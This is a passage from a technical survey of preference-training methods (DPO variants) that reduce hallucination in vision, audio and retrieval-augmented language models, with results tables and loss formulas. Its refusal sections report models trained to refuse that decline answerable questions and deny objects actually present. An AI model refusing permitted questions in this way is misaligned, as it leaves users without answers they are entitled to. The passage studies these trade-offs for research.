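ACPO, which trains on both kinds of pair, raised accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound from 74.0 to 79.9 per cent. Ordinary DPO reached 76.0 and a reimplementation of OmniDPO reached 78.4. ACPO's lead over OmniDPO is small, and 40 per cent of its training examples were of the OmniDPO type. Its lead was larger when models had to describe sounds that did not match the picture. There it scored 30.6 on a measure of overlap with reference captions, compared with 18.9 for OmniDPO and 13.1 before training. That test closely resembles the attribution pairs, which may explain some of the gain.

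### Which rejected inputs work

Rejected inputs, like rejected responses, can be too easy to identify. A model can recognise a black image or pure noise as abnormal without checking whether the image supports the answer. The most informative rejected input looks normal but differs from the original in the part that the answer depends on.

Chaubey and colleagues compared four kinds of rejected input for their emotion model. They replaced either both sound and picture every time or only what the question was about, such as the picture for a question about facial expression. The table gives F1 scores on their stress test of emotional cues.

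| Rejected input | Both replaced | Only the relevant part replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| A random clip | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| The same clip with noise | 80.9 | 86.7 |
| A clip with a different emotion | 81.3 | 87.8 |

When only the relevant part changed, clips with a different emotion beat random clips by 5.7 points. Using hallucinated and misattributed responses instead of irrelevant ones gave a similar advantage of 6.4 points on the same test. But most random clips also show a different emotion, so the 5.7-point gain may come largely from removing the few that show the same one. When a clip shows the same emotion, the chosen response might still be correct, and the pair would be mislabelled.

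Replacing only the relevant part mattered at least as much as the choice of clip, adding 6.5 points for clips with a different emotion. When both parts change, the model can detect the swap from either one, so a question about a facial expression may train it to rely on the voice.

A further test supports this explanation. Chaubey and colleagues replaced the sound for questions about the picture, where the sound should make no difference, and measured the change in the average log-likelihood of the right answer. The change was 0.78 in the base model, 0.43 after training without rejected inputs, and only 0.04 after training with the full method.

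Huang and colleagues report a much larger effect of the rejected input for video. Accuracy was 67.2 per cent with reversed videos, 54.3 with random videos, 52.1 with half the frames masked and 50.2 with black frames. A reversed video contains the same people and objects as the original, so only the order of events can distinguish them. However, their full method also scores exactly 54.3 on VideoHallucer and 67.2 on EventHallusion, and their plot covers both benchmarks. Some or all of the 13-point gap between reversed and random videos may therefore come from mixing up the two benchmarks.

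Images give a more reliable comparison. In *mDPO*, 27.0 per cent of responses mentioned an absent object when the rejected image was a crop of the original, compared with 40.7 per cent when it was a random image. Wu and colleagues found that erasing or replacing an object mentioned in the answer worked better than cropping the image, adding noise or using a random image. Editing the object guarantees that the change affects the answer, while a crop might leave the object in view.

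They found a similar pattern for questions. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 25.6 per cent with an edited question as the rejected one. It was 39.9 per cent with a random question, worse than the 30.9 per cent without any rejected questions. On Object HalBench, though, the random questions helped slightly.

The best distance can depend on the kind of pair. In ACPO, sensitivity pairs worked best when the new soundtrack was similar to what one would expect from the picture, which is consistent with the other results. But attribution pairs worked best with very different soundtracks. This makes sense because their chosen response describes the new sound, and that description would be easier to guess from the picture if the soundtrack were similar.

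Close alternatives are also more likely to be mislabelled. Reversing a video changes the answer to "what happened first?" but not to "what colour is the car?". If the dataset treats the reversed video as a rejected input for both questions, training on the colour question makes a grounded answer less probable. Subtle hallucinations in rejected responses involve the same trade-off, because the most informative examples are also the hardest to label correctly.

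### A penalty for answers that the text suggests

Chaubey and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of text directly. A language model that sees only the question may expect a sad person to be crying, whether or not anyone in the clip is. They estimate this expectation with π_text, the language model inside their base model, and change the loss for a pair to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)] - \gamma\,[\log \pi_{\text{text}}(y_c \mid q) - \log \pi_{\text{text}}(y_r \mid q)]\big)$$

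where q is the question and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training does not change π_text, so the second bracket is a fixed number for each pair that raises or lowers its margin. With two rejected responses, they apply the same weights in this bracket as in the first.

Removing the penalty from the full method lowered accuracy on invented cues from 97.6 to 77.8 per cent, but on misattributed cues only from 92.7 to 87.1 per cent. This difference fits the purpose of the penalty, because invented cues are typically those that text alone suggests, whereas misattributed cues are present in the clip. A γ of 0.1 was enough for a large improvement, and values above 0.2 added little.

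The printed formula does not fully explain this result. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the text-only model gives the hallucinated response a log-probability 5 higher than it gives the chosen one. The formula then adds 1 to the margin, and the pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response has the higher log-probability by the same amount, the weight starts at 0.73. Training would therefore give more weight to pairs that can be ranked correctly from the text alone than to pairs where the text is misleading.

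Applying DPO's derivation to a reward that penalises answers the text makes likely gives a loss with a plus sign before γ. The pair with the tempting hallucination would then start at 0.73. The minus sign may be a misprint, or the penalty may work for some other reason. The improvement on invented cues is large, so the idea is worth testing with both signs.

### Edited responses and the model's own mistakes

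On-policy rejected responses, which are sampled from the model being trained, avoid some of these giveaways. A hallucination sampled this way is fairly probable under the model, so low probability alone can't identify it as the rejected response. If the chosen response comes from the same model, the two are also likely to be similar in style.

Wu and colleagues compared two existing datasets that differ in this respect. POVID creates rejected responses by adding errors to correct answers, while RLAIF-V has a stronger model rank sampled answers. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, which was 52.7 per cent before training.

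| Training | POVID | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0 | 36.6 |
| EMPO | 49.1 | 25.6 |

RLAIF-V did much better with both methods. Wu and colleagues present this as a comparison of rejected responses, but the two sets also have different images, questions and chosen responses, and the POVID set has about 17,000 pairs while the RLAIF-V set has about 81,000. It is also unclear how the responses were produced. One passage attributes POVID's errors to GPT-4V and another to a model that answered from an altered image and question. The RLAIF-V answers come from LLaVA-1.5 according to one passage and from several open models according to another.

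The number of pairs is probably not the main reason for the gap. Yang and colleagues tested published versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with each method, using datasets of 17,000 pairs for POVID and 16,000 for RLAIF-V. On AMBER, which measures hallucinations in descriptions of 1,004 images, the hallucination rate was 34.7 per cent before training, 34.3 after POVID and 16.2 after RLAIF-V. The chosen responses and the training procedure also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rejected responses either.

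Yang and colleagues argue that the chosen response needs to be on-policy as well. DPO penalises divergence from the reference model, and this divergence becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, so the trained model can never learn such an answer. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the strict argument seldom applies, but a weaker version does.

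Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −150 and training raises it to −90. If the rejected response has not changed and β is 0.1, the margin is 6 and the gradient weight is 0.0025. Training on the pair has almost stopped, but the model may still be very unlikely to write the chosen response. Yang and colleagues observed something similar when DPO barely changed the average log-probability per token of 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected.

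Their method, OPA-DPO, has the following steps.

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V corrects the hallucinations in each answer with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and on reference answers makes both more probable.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, with the corrected and reference answers as chosen responses and the original answers as rejected ones. It also uses partly masked images as rejected inputs.

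The table shows results on AMBER after training on 4,800 examples. Coverage is the percentage of the objects in an image that the model mentions.

| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 | 47.9 |

Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with DPO alone. Coverage barely changed for the 7B model but fell from 50.4 to 48.3 per cent for the 13B model. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower hallucination rate to the chosen responses having become on-policy, but fine-tuning on corrected answers also helps by itself. For the 7B model, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate by 11.5 points and DPO alone by 12.1, while both together reduced it by 23.1, about the sum of the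 two. The 13B result supports the on-policy explanation better, since the separate reductions were 10.4 and 4.3 points but the combined reduction was 19.0. Fine-tuning on equally accurate answers about other images would show how much of the benefit depends on making these particular chosen responses more probable.

All DPO runs in this comparison used the model's own answers as rejected responses, so they cannot show whether edited answers would have done worse. Sampling rejected responses from the model may not be necessary, since wrong solutions written for the purpose worked better on average than the models' own mistakes in the mathematics experiment by Di and colleagues.

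## Retrieved documents, refusals and false denials

Many systems answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds passages and adds them to the model's input. Some of these passages are usually irrelevant to the question, so a wrong answer can come from an unhelpful passage, from what the model learned in training, or from neither. The model can also decline to answer, so a developer has to decide when "I don't know" is the chosen response and when it is the rejected one.

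*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election. The model's answer from its training is Joe Biden. One passage reports that Biden has dropped out, that Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee and that Senator Mark Kelly is a possible running mate. Another is about 1968, when Lyndon Johnson withdrew and Hubert Humphrey became the nominee. If a search returns both passages, the chosen response is "Kamala Harris". The last row of the table is an added example.

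| Rejected answer | Source of the error | What rejecting it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Memory, against the document | To follow the document when it disagrees with memory |
| Mark Kelly | The right passage, misread | To check what the passage says about each name |
| Hubert Humphrey | A passage about another election | To check that a passage bears on the question |
| Elizabeth Warren | Neither memory nor the documents | To avoid names that have no source |

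All four answers are hallucinated, and the Humphrey answer becomes misattributed if it cites the 1968 passage as evidence.

### Rejecting what the model remembers

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early method, concentrated on answers from memory. The team took facts from Wikidata, a public database, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and then changed the facts in the passages. In one example, the English footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American, and the president of the United States becomes Željko Komšić. The question is who heads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The chosen response is Komšić, which is false but grounded in the altered passages, and the rejected response is the true answer, Charles III, which the passages don't support.

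The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the altered passage when it contained one changed fact.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Fine-tuning had so little effect that its settings may have been too weak for a fair comparison. But the gains from DPO are large, and they carried over to altered passages from another dataset, Natural Questions. On those, the four models followed the passage in 89 to 98 per cent of cases, up from 51 to 61 per cent.

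All the pairs share a weakness because the rejected response is always the model's remembered answer. The model can widen the margin by making such answers less probable, without using the passage. Training on these pairs does not seem to have made the models less truthful in general, as their scores on TruthfulQA, a test without documents, changed by about two points at most. But Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively test ordinary retrieval, where most passages agree with the model's memory or are irrelevant to the question.

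Later work questions whether following the document is the right goal. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes answers that followed a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article, although the model had the correct information in memory. It argues against methods that decide in advance whether to favour the document or the model's memory. One such method, AdaCAD, increases the document's influence while the model is writing. In the paper's tests, when the document was wrong but the model had the right answer in memory, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary prompting. AdaCAD involves no preference training, but a model trained only on pairs like the Bobby Moore one could fail in the same way.

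Two successors train the model to choose between its memory and the retrieved documents. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to preserve correct memories. On questions the model could answer unaided, this method did about 23 per cent better than ordinary reinforcement learning with retrieval when the documents were misleading. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) trains on documents that may be correct, wrong, self-contradictory or irrelevant.

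These methods are meant to train the model to give true answers, whether or not the retrieved text supports them. If a retrieved article wrongly says Google was founded in 2001, the rejected response would be "2001" under these methods and "1998" under a grounding method. Mixing pairs from both kinds of dataset would train the model towards contradictory behaviours unless the prompt made clear which one the user wanted.

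### When no passage has the answer

KnowPO trains the model to follow a passage that answers the question and to use its memory if none does. With only the 1968 passage, the chosen response therefore states that the supplied documents do not answer the question, then gives "Joe Biden". The rejected response is "Hubert Humphrey". The chosen answer is still ungrounded, although the response makes clear that it does not come from the documents.

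Zhang and colleagues gave the model four documents for each question. In some cases one document contained an answer that contradicted the model's memory, and in others none contained an answer. They trained the model with instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on examples of the right behaviour) and then DPO. The table shows, as percentages, how often the models followed the right passage and how often they returned to their remembered answer when the passages were irrelevant.

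| Training | Baichuan2-7B, right passage | Baichuan2-7B, irrelevant passages | Llama-2-13B, right passage | Llama-2-13B, irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 9.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
| Instruction tuning only | 71.1 | 36.5 | 76.0 | 42.9 |
| DPO only | 69.4 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 42.9 |
| Both | 80.6 | 38.8 | 76.1 | 44.6 |
| Both, answer lengths not matched | 54.5 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 |

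Instruction tuning and DPO each produced most of the gain when used alone. Adding DPO to instruction tuning helped Baichuan2-7B follow the right passage but made almost no difference to Llama-2-13B. Even after both stages, the models returned to their remembered answer less than half the time when the passage was irrelevant.

Answer length mattered more than the second stage of training. Answers from memory were originally longer than answers from the documents, so the models learned to prefer long answers and ignored the documents more often. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by rewriting all the answers in a standard format.

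The rewriting also made it harder to tell chosen responses from rejected ones by wording. The sentence "Supplemental knowledge does not answer this question" introduces the Biden answer whether or not the documents mention Harris. This response is chosen when the documents contain only the 1968 passage, but rejected when they include the passage about Harris, in which case its opening is a false denial. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the model has to use the documents to determine which label applies.

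Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of pairs whose rejected response ignored the right passage to pairs whose rejected response used an irrelevant one, from 0.2 to 5. Higher ratios made the model follow documents more often, including irrelevant ones, while lower ratios made it ignore documents more often, including useful ones. The researchers settled on a ratio of 1.

### Rejecting wrong refusals

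A stricter policy is to refuse whenever the documents do not contain the answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) trains models to do this with a method called Trust-Align. Its rejected responses include wrong answers, unnecessary or unsuitable citations, answers to unanswerable questions and refusals of answerable ones.

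Song and colleagues collected about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents, some with the necessary documents removed. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B made at least one of these errors on about 40,000 of them, including 13,067 where it answered but should have refused and 8,786 where it refused an answerable question. They used the more serious half, about 19,000 responses, as the rejected responses. GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses from claims known to be correct, except for unanswerable questions, where the chosen response was a fixed refusal.

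The next table compares fine-tuning on the chosen responses with the full method for Llama-3-8B on three sets of questions. The refusal score measures how well the model decides whether to answer, and the citation score measures whether its citations support its statements. Both range from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Refusal score, fine-tuning | Refusal score, DPO | Citation score, fine-tuning | Citation score, DPO |
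|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 66.1 | 65.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| QAMPARI | 71.1 | 70.7 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| ELI5 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

For this model, the rejected responses improved citations but not decisions about when to refuse. Fine-tuning on examples of answers and refusals was enough for those decisions.

The DPO model also refused too often. It answered 535 ASQA questions, although 610 were answerable, and 155 ELI5 questions, although 207 were answerable. It must have refused at least 12 per cent of the answerable questions in ASQA and 25 per cent in ELI5, even though its training data included such refusals as rejected responses. The true rates are higher if it also answered some unanswerable questions.

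Leaving all the unanswerable questions out of the training data had the opposite effect. Both Llama models that Song and colleagues trained this way answered every ASQA question, including the 338 that could not be answered from the documents. If the chosen response always gives an answer, a model does not learn when to refuse.

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a successor to this approach, also takes the model's memory into account. It sorts questions by whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and whether the model can answer without them, which it tests by sampling several answers with no documents provided.

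| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Right answer | Wrong answer from the passages, "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Right answer | Wrong answer despite the passages, wrong answer from memory, "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answer from memory, wrong answer from the passages, right answer |

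In the last row even the right answer is rejected, because neither source supports it and a model that gave it would be guessing.

Sun and colleagues applied the method to a Llama-2-7B model that other researchers had already trained to cope with noisy documents. Before the new training, the model never refused. Afterwards, it refused 65.0 per cent of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer, while its share of correct answers to the remaining questions fell from 70.2 to 63.7 per cent. About 38 per cent of its refusals were on questions that at least one of these sources could have answered.

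The hallucinated rejected responses contributed to both changes. Without either kind of wrong answer among the rejected responses, correct refusals fell to 38.5 per cent and correct answers rose to 68.5 per cent. Without the questions in the last row, the model stopped refusing altogether. Without the ordinary fine-tuning term in the loss, correct refusals fell to 3.5 per cent, so DPO by itself had hardly taught the model to write the refusal.

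Sun and colleagues also tested a policy closer to strict grounding, in which the right answer was the chosen response only if the passages contained it. This raised correct refusals to 77.3 per cent but lowered overall accuracy from 64.1 to 58.9 per cent. Their accuracy measure counts a correct answer from memory as a success, so a model scores lower for keeping to its documents.

### Why refusal pairs have to go both ways

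If "I don't know" is always the chosen response and a hallucinated answer is always the rejected one, the model can separate every pair by its wording. DPO then keeps making refusals more probable for any question.

Adding pairs in the other direction removes this shortcut only if the two directions are balanced. Let p be the share of pairs in which the refusal is the chosen response. Suppose the model ignores the input and gives every refusal the same margin m over the corresponding answer. Its average loss is

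$$-p\,\log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If p is 0.5, the best margin is zero, and the model can lower its loss only by using the input. If p is 0.8 and β is 0.1, the best margin is 1.39, which multiplies the initial odds of a refusal over an answer by about a million. Even if p is only 0.55, with the same β, the factor is about 7. Most training runs stop well before this optimum, but the calculation shows how a modest imbalance can produce a strong tendency to refuse.

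The DB3 team's contest entry, described earlier, used both directions, with "I don't know" as the rejected response when its system could answer. Under the contest's scoring, a model with a probability P of being right gains 2P − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever P is above 0.5. If a wrong answer lost four points instead of one, the threshold would be 0.8, so the right number of refusals depends on how much harm an error does.

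The team classified a question as unanswerable if its system got the answer wrong, even when the retrieved pages contained the right answer. That suits the contest, but it trains the model to refuse some questions whose answers are in its input. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* describes the training as "highly unstable" and reports no separate result for the DPO step. The team trained many versions and combined the best ones, but its more elaborate combinations overfitted the validation data. Its entry still won one of the three tasks and came second in the others.

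Instability also occurs outside DPO. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents with reinforcement learning and found that a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led an agent to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time. Changing the share of unanswerable questions, rather than the reward, produced either too many refusals or too few. *Abstain-R1* (2026) had more success training a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards for both correct refusals and useful explanations of what was missing. The model's refusals also improved on two benchmarks not used in training.

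Results can also vary by model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained vision-language models to refuse questions that an image cannot answer. In one test condition, the refusal rate after DPO was 31.1 per cent for InternVL3-8B and 88.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. About a quarter of the Qwen model's responses mixed a refusal with an answer, so it still sometimes guessed despite its high refusal rate.

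### What a refusal should claim

The wording of the chosen refusal matters too. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The retrieved pages dated from before April 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions were about features that the game's wiki documented only later. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Gemma 4 31B replied correctly that the documents did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points, although it provides 4.

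The Qwen answer is hallucinated, because an item may exist even if a document does not mention it. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of answer a "premise denial" and do not count it as a correct refusal. In preference data, the chosen response should therefore be "the documents do not say", and a premise denial would probably make a useful rejected response. If the developer is unsure whether the documents contain the answer, "I don't know" is safer, because it makes no claim about them.

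Their results show the same trade-off as the training experiments. With one round of retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning correctly refused 87.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 78.7 per cent of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next 80B attempted 99.4 per cent of the answerable questions but correctly refused only 13.0 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

### The cost of learning to say no

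Questions about images are different because a model given the whole image can often detect that an object is absent. "There is no chair" is then a grounded answer and a suitable chosen response. But if too many chosen responses are denials, the model may start denying the presence of objects that are in the image.

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) measured this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of their test questions contain a false premise, such as what logo is on a batter's cap when nobody in the picture is wearing a cap. They had GPT-5-mini score the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. A score of 2 meant that both mentioned the same objects but differed in details such as colour. A score of 3 meant a clear contrast, for example when the chosen response correctly said an object was absent and the rejected one described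 it. They then trained three versions of the model on 9,000 pairs each. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Objects present | Unrelated absent objects | Plausible absent objects | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Weaker contrast (score 2) | 88.4 | 94.2 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| Clear contrast (score 3) | 74.7 | 97.3 | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| Half of each | 80.8 | 96.3 | 84.7 | 79.5 |

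Training on clear-contrast pairs made the model most resistant to false premises, but it then denied that a quarter of the objects in the picture were there. Training on the mixture kept most of the resistance and recovered about six points of recognition. The false-premise score somewhat overstates resistance, because the judge was told to count vague answers as resistance too.

Khayatan and colleagues attribute the loss to the higher share of clear-contrast pairs with a negative chosen answer. The yes/no results fit this explanation. Signal detection theory has a standard measure, d′, of how well someone can tell two cases apart regardless of any bias towards "yes" or "no":

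$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on present objects}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on absent objects})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Using the plausible absent objects, d′ is 1.85 before training, 1.86 after training on weaker-contrast pairs, and 1.89 for both the clear-contrast pairs and the mixture. By this measure, training made the model much more willing to say "no" but hardly any better at seeing whether an object was there.

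The change on false-premise questions was more useful. On CP-Bench, another test of this kind, the untrained model accepted every true premise and almost every false one. After the main training run on about 20,000 pairs, it accepted 75.5 per cent of the true premises and rejected 71.2 per cent of the false ones. It had started to distinguish between them, but it also wrongly denied many true premises.

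No run tested this explanation directly, because none kept the contrast high while balancing positive and negative chosen answers. A suitable dataset would match each clear-contrast pair whose chosen answer is "no" with an equally clear pair whose chosen answer is "yes" and whose rejected response is a false denial. Ideally, both pairs would use the same question with different images, so that the model could not infer the answer from the question's wording.

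Using equal numbers of true-premise and false-premise questions may not be enough to prevent false denials. Khayatan and colleagues did this in their main runs and still found them. With Qwen2-VL-7B, recognition of present objects stayed at about 93 per cent and resistance to false premises rose from 58.0 to 80.4 per cent. But on CP-Bench, the share of true premises that the model accepted fell from 88.0 to 75.3 per cent. A developer who tested only the recognition of present objects would have missed this loss.

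Some hallucinated rejected responses avoid the problem because neither response in the pair is a denial, so the model cannot separate them by learning to say "no". For example, the chosen response may describe the lights on a skyscraper as blue and white, and the rejected one as red and yellow. When Khayatan and colleagues replaced such pairs with the same number of other pairs, results worsened on all the benchmarks in that comparison.
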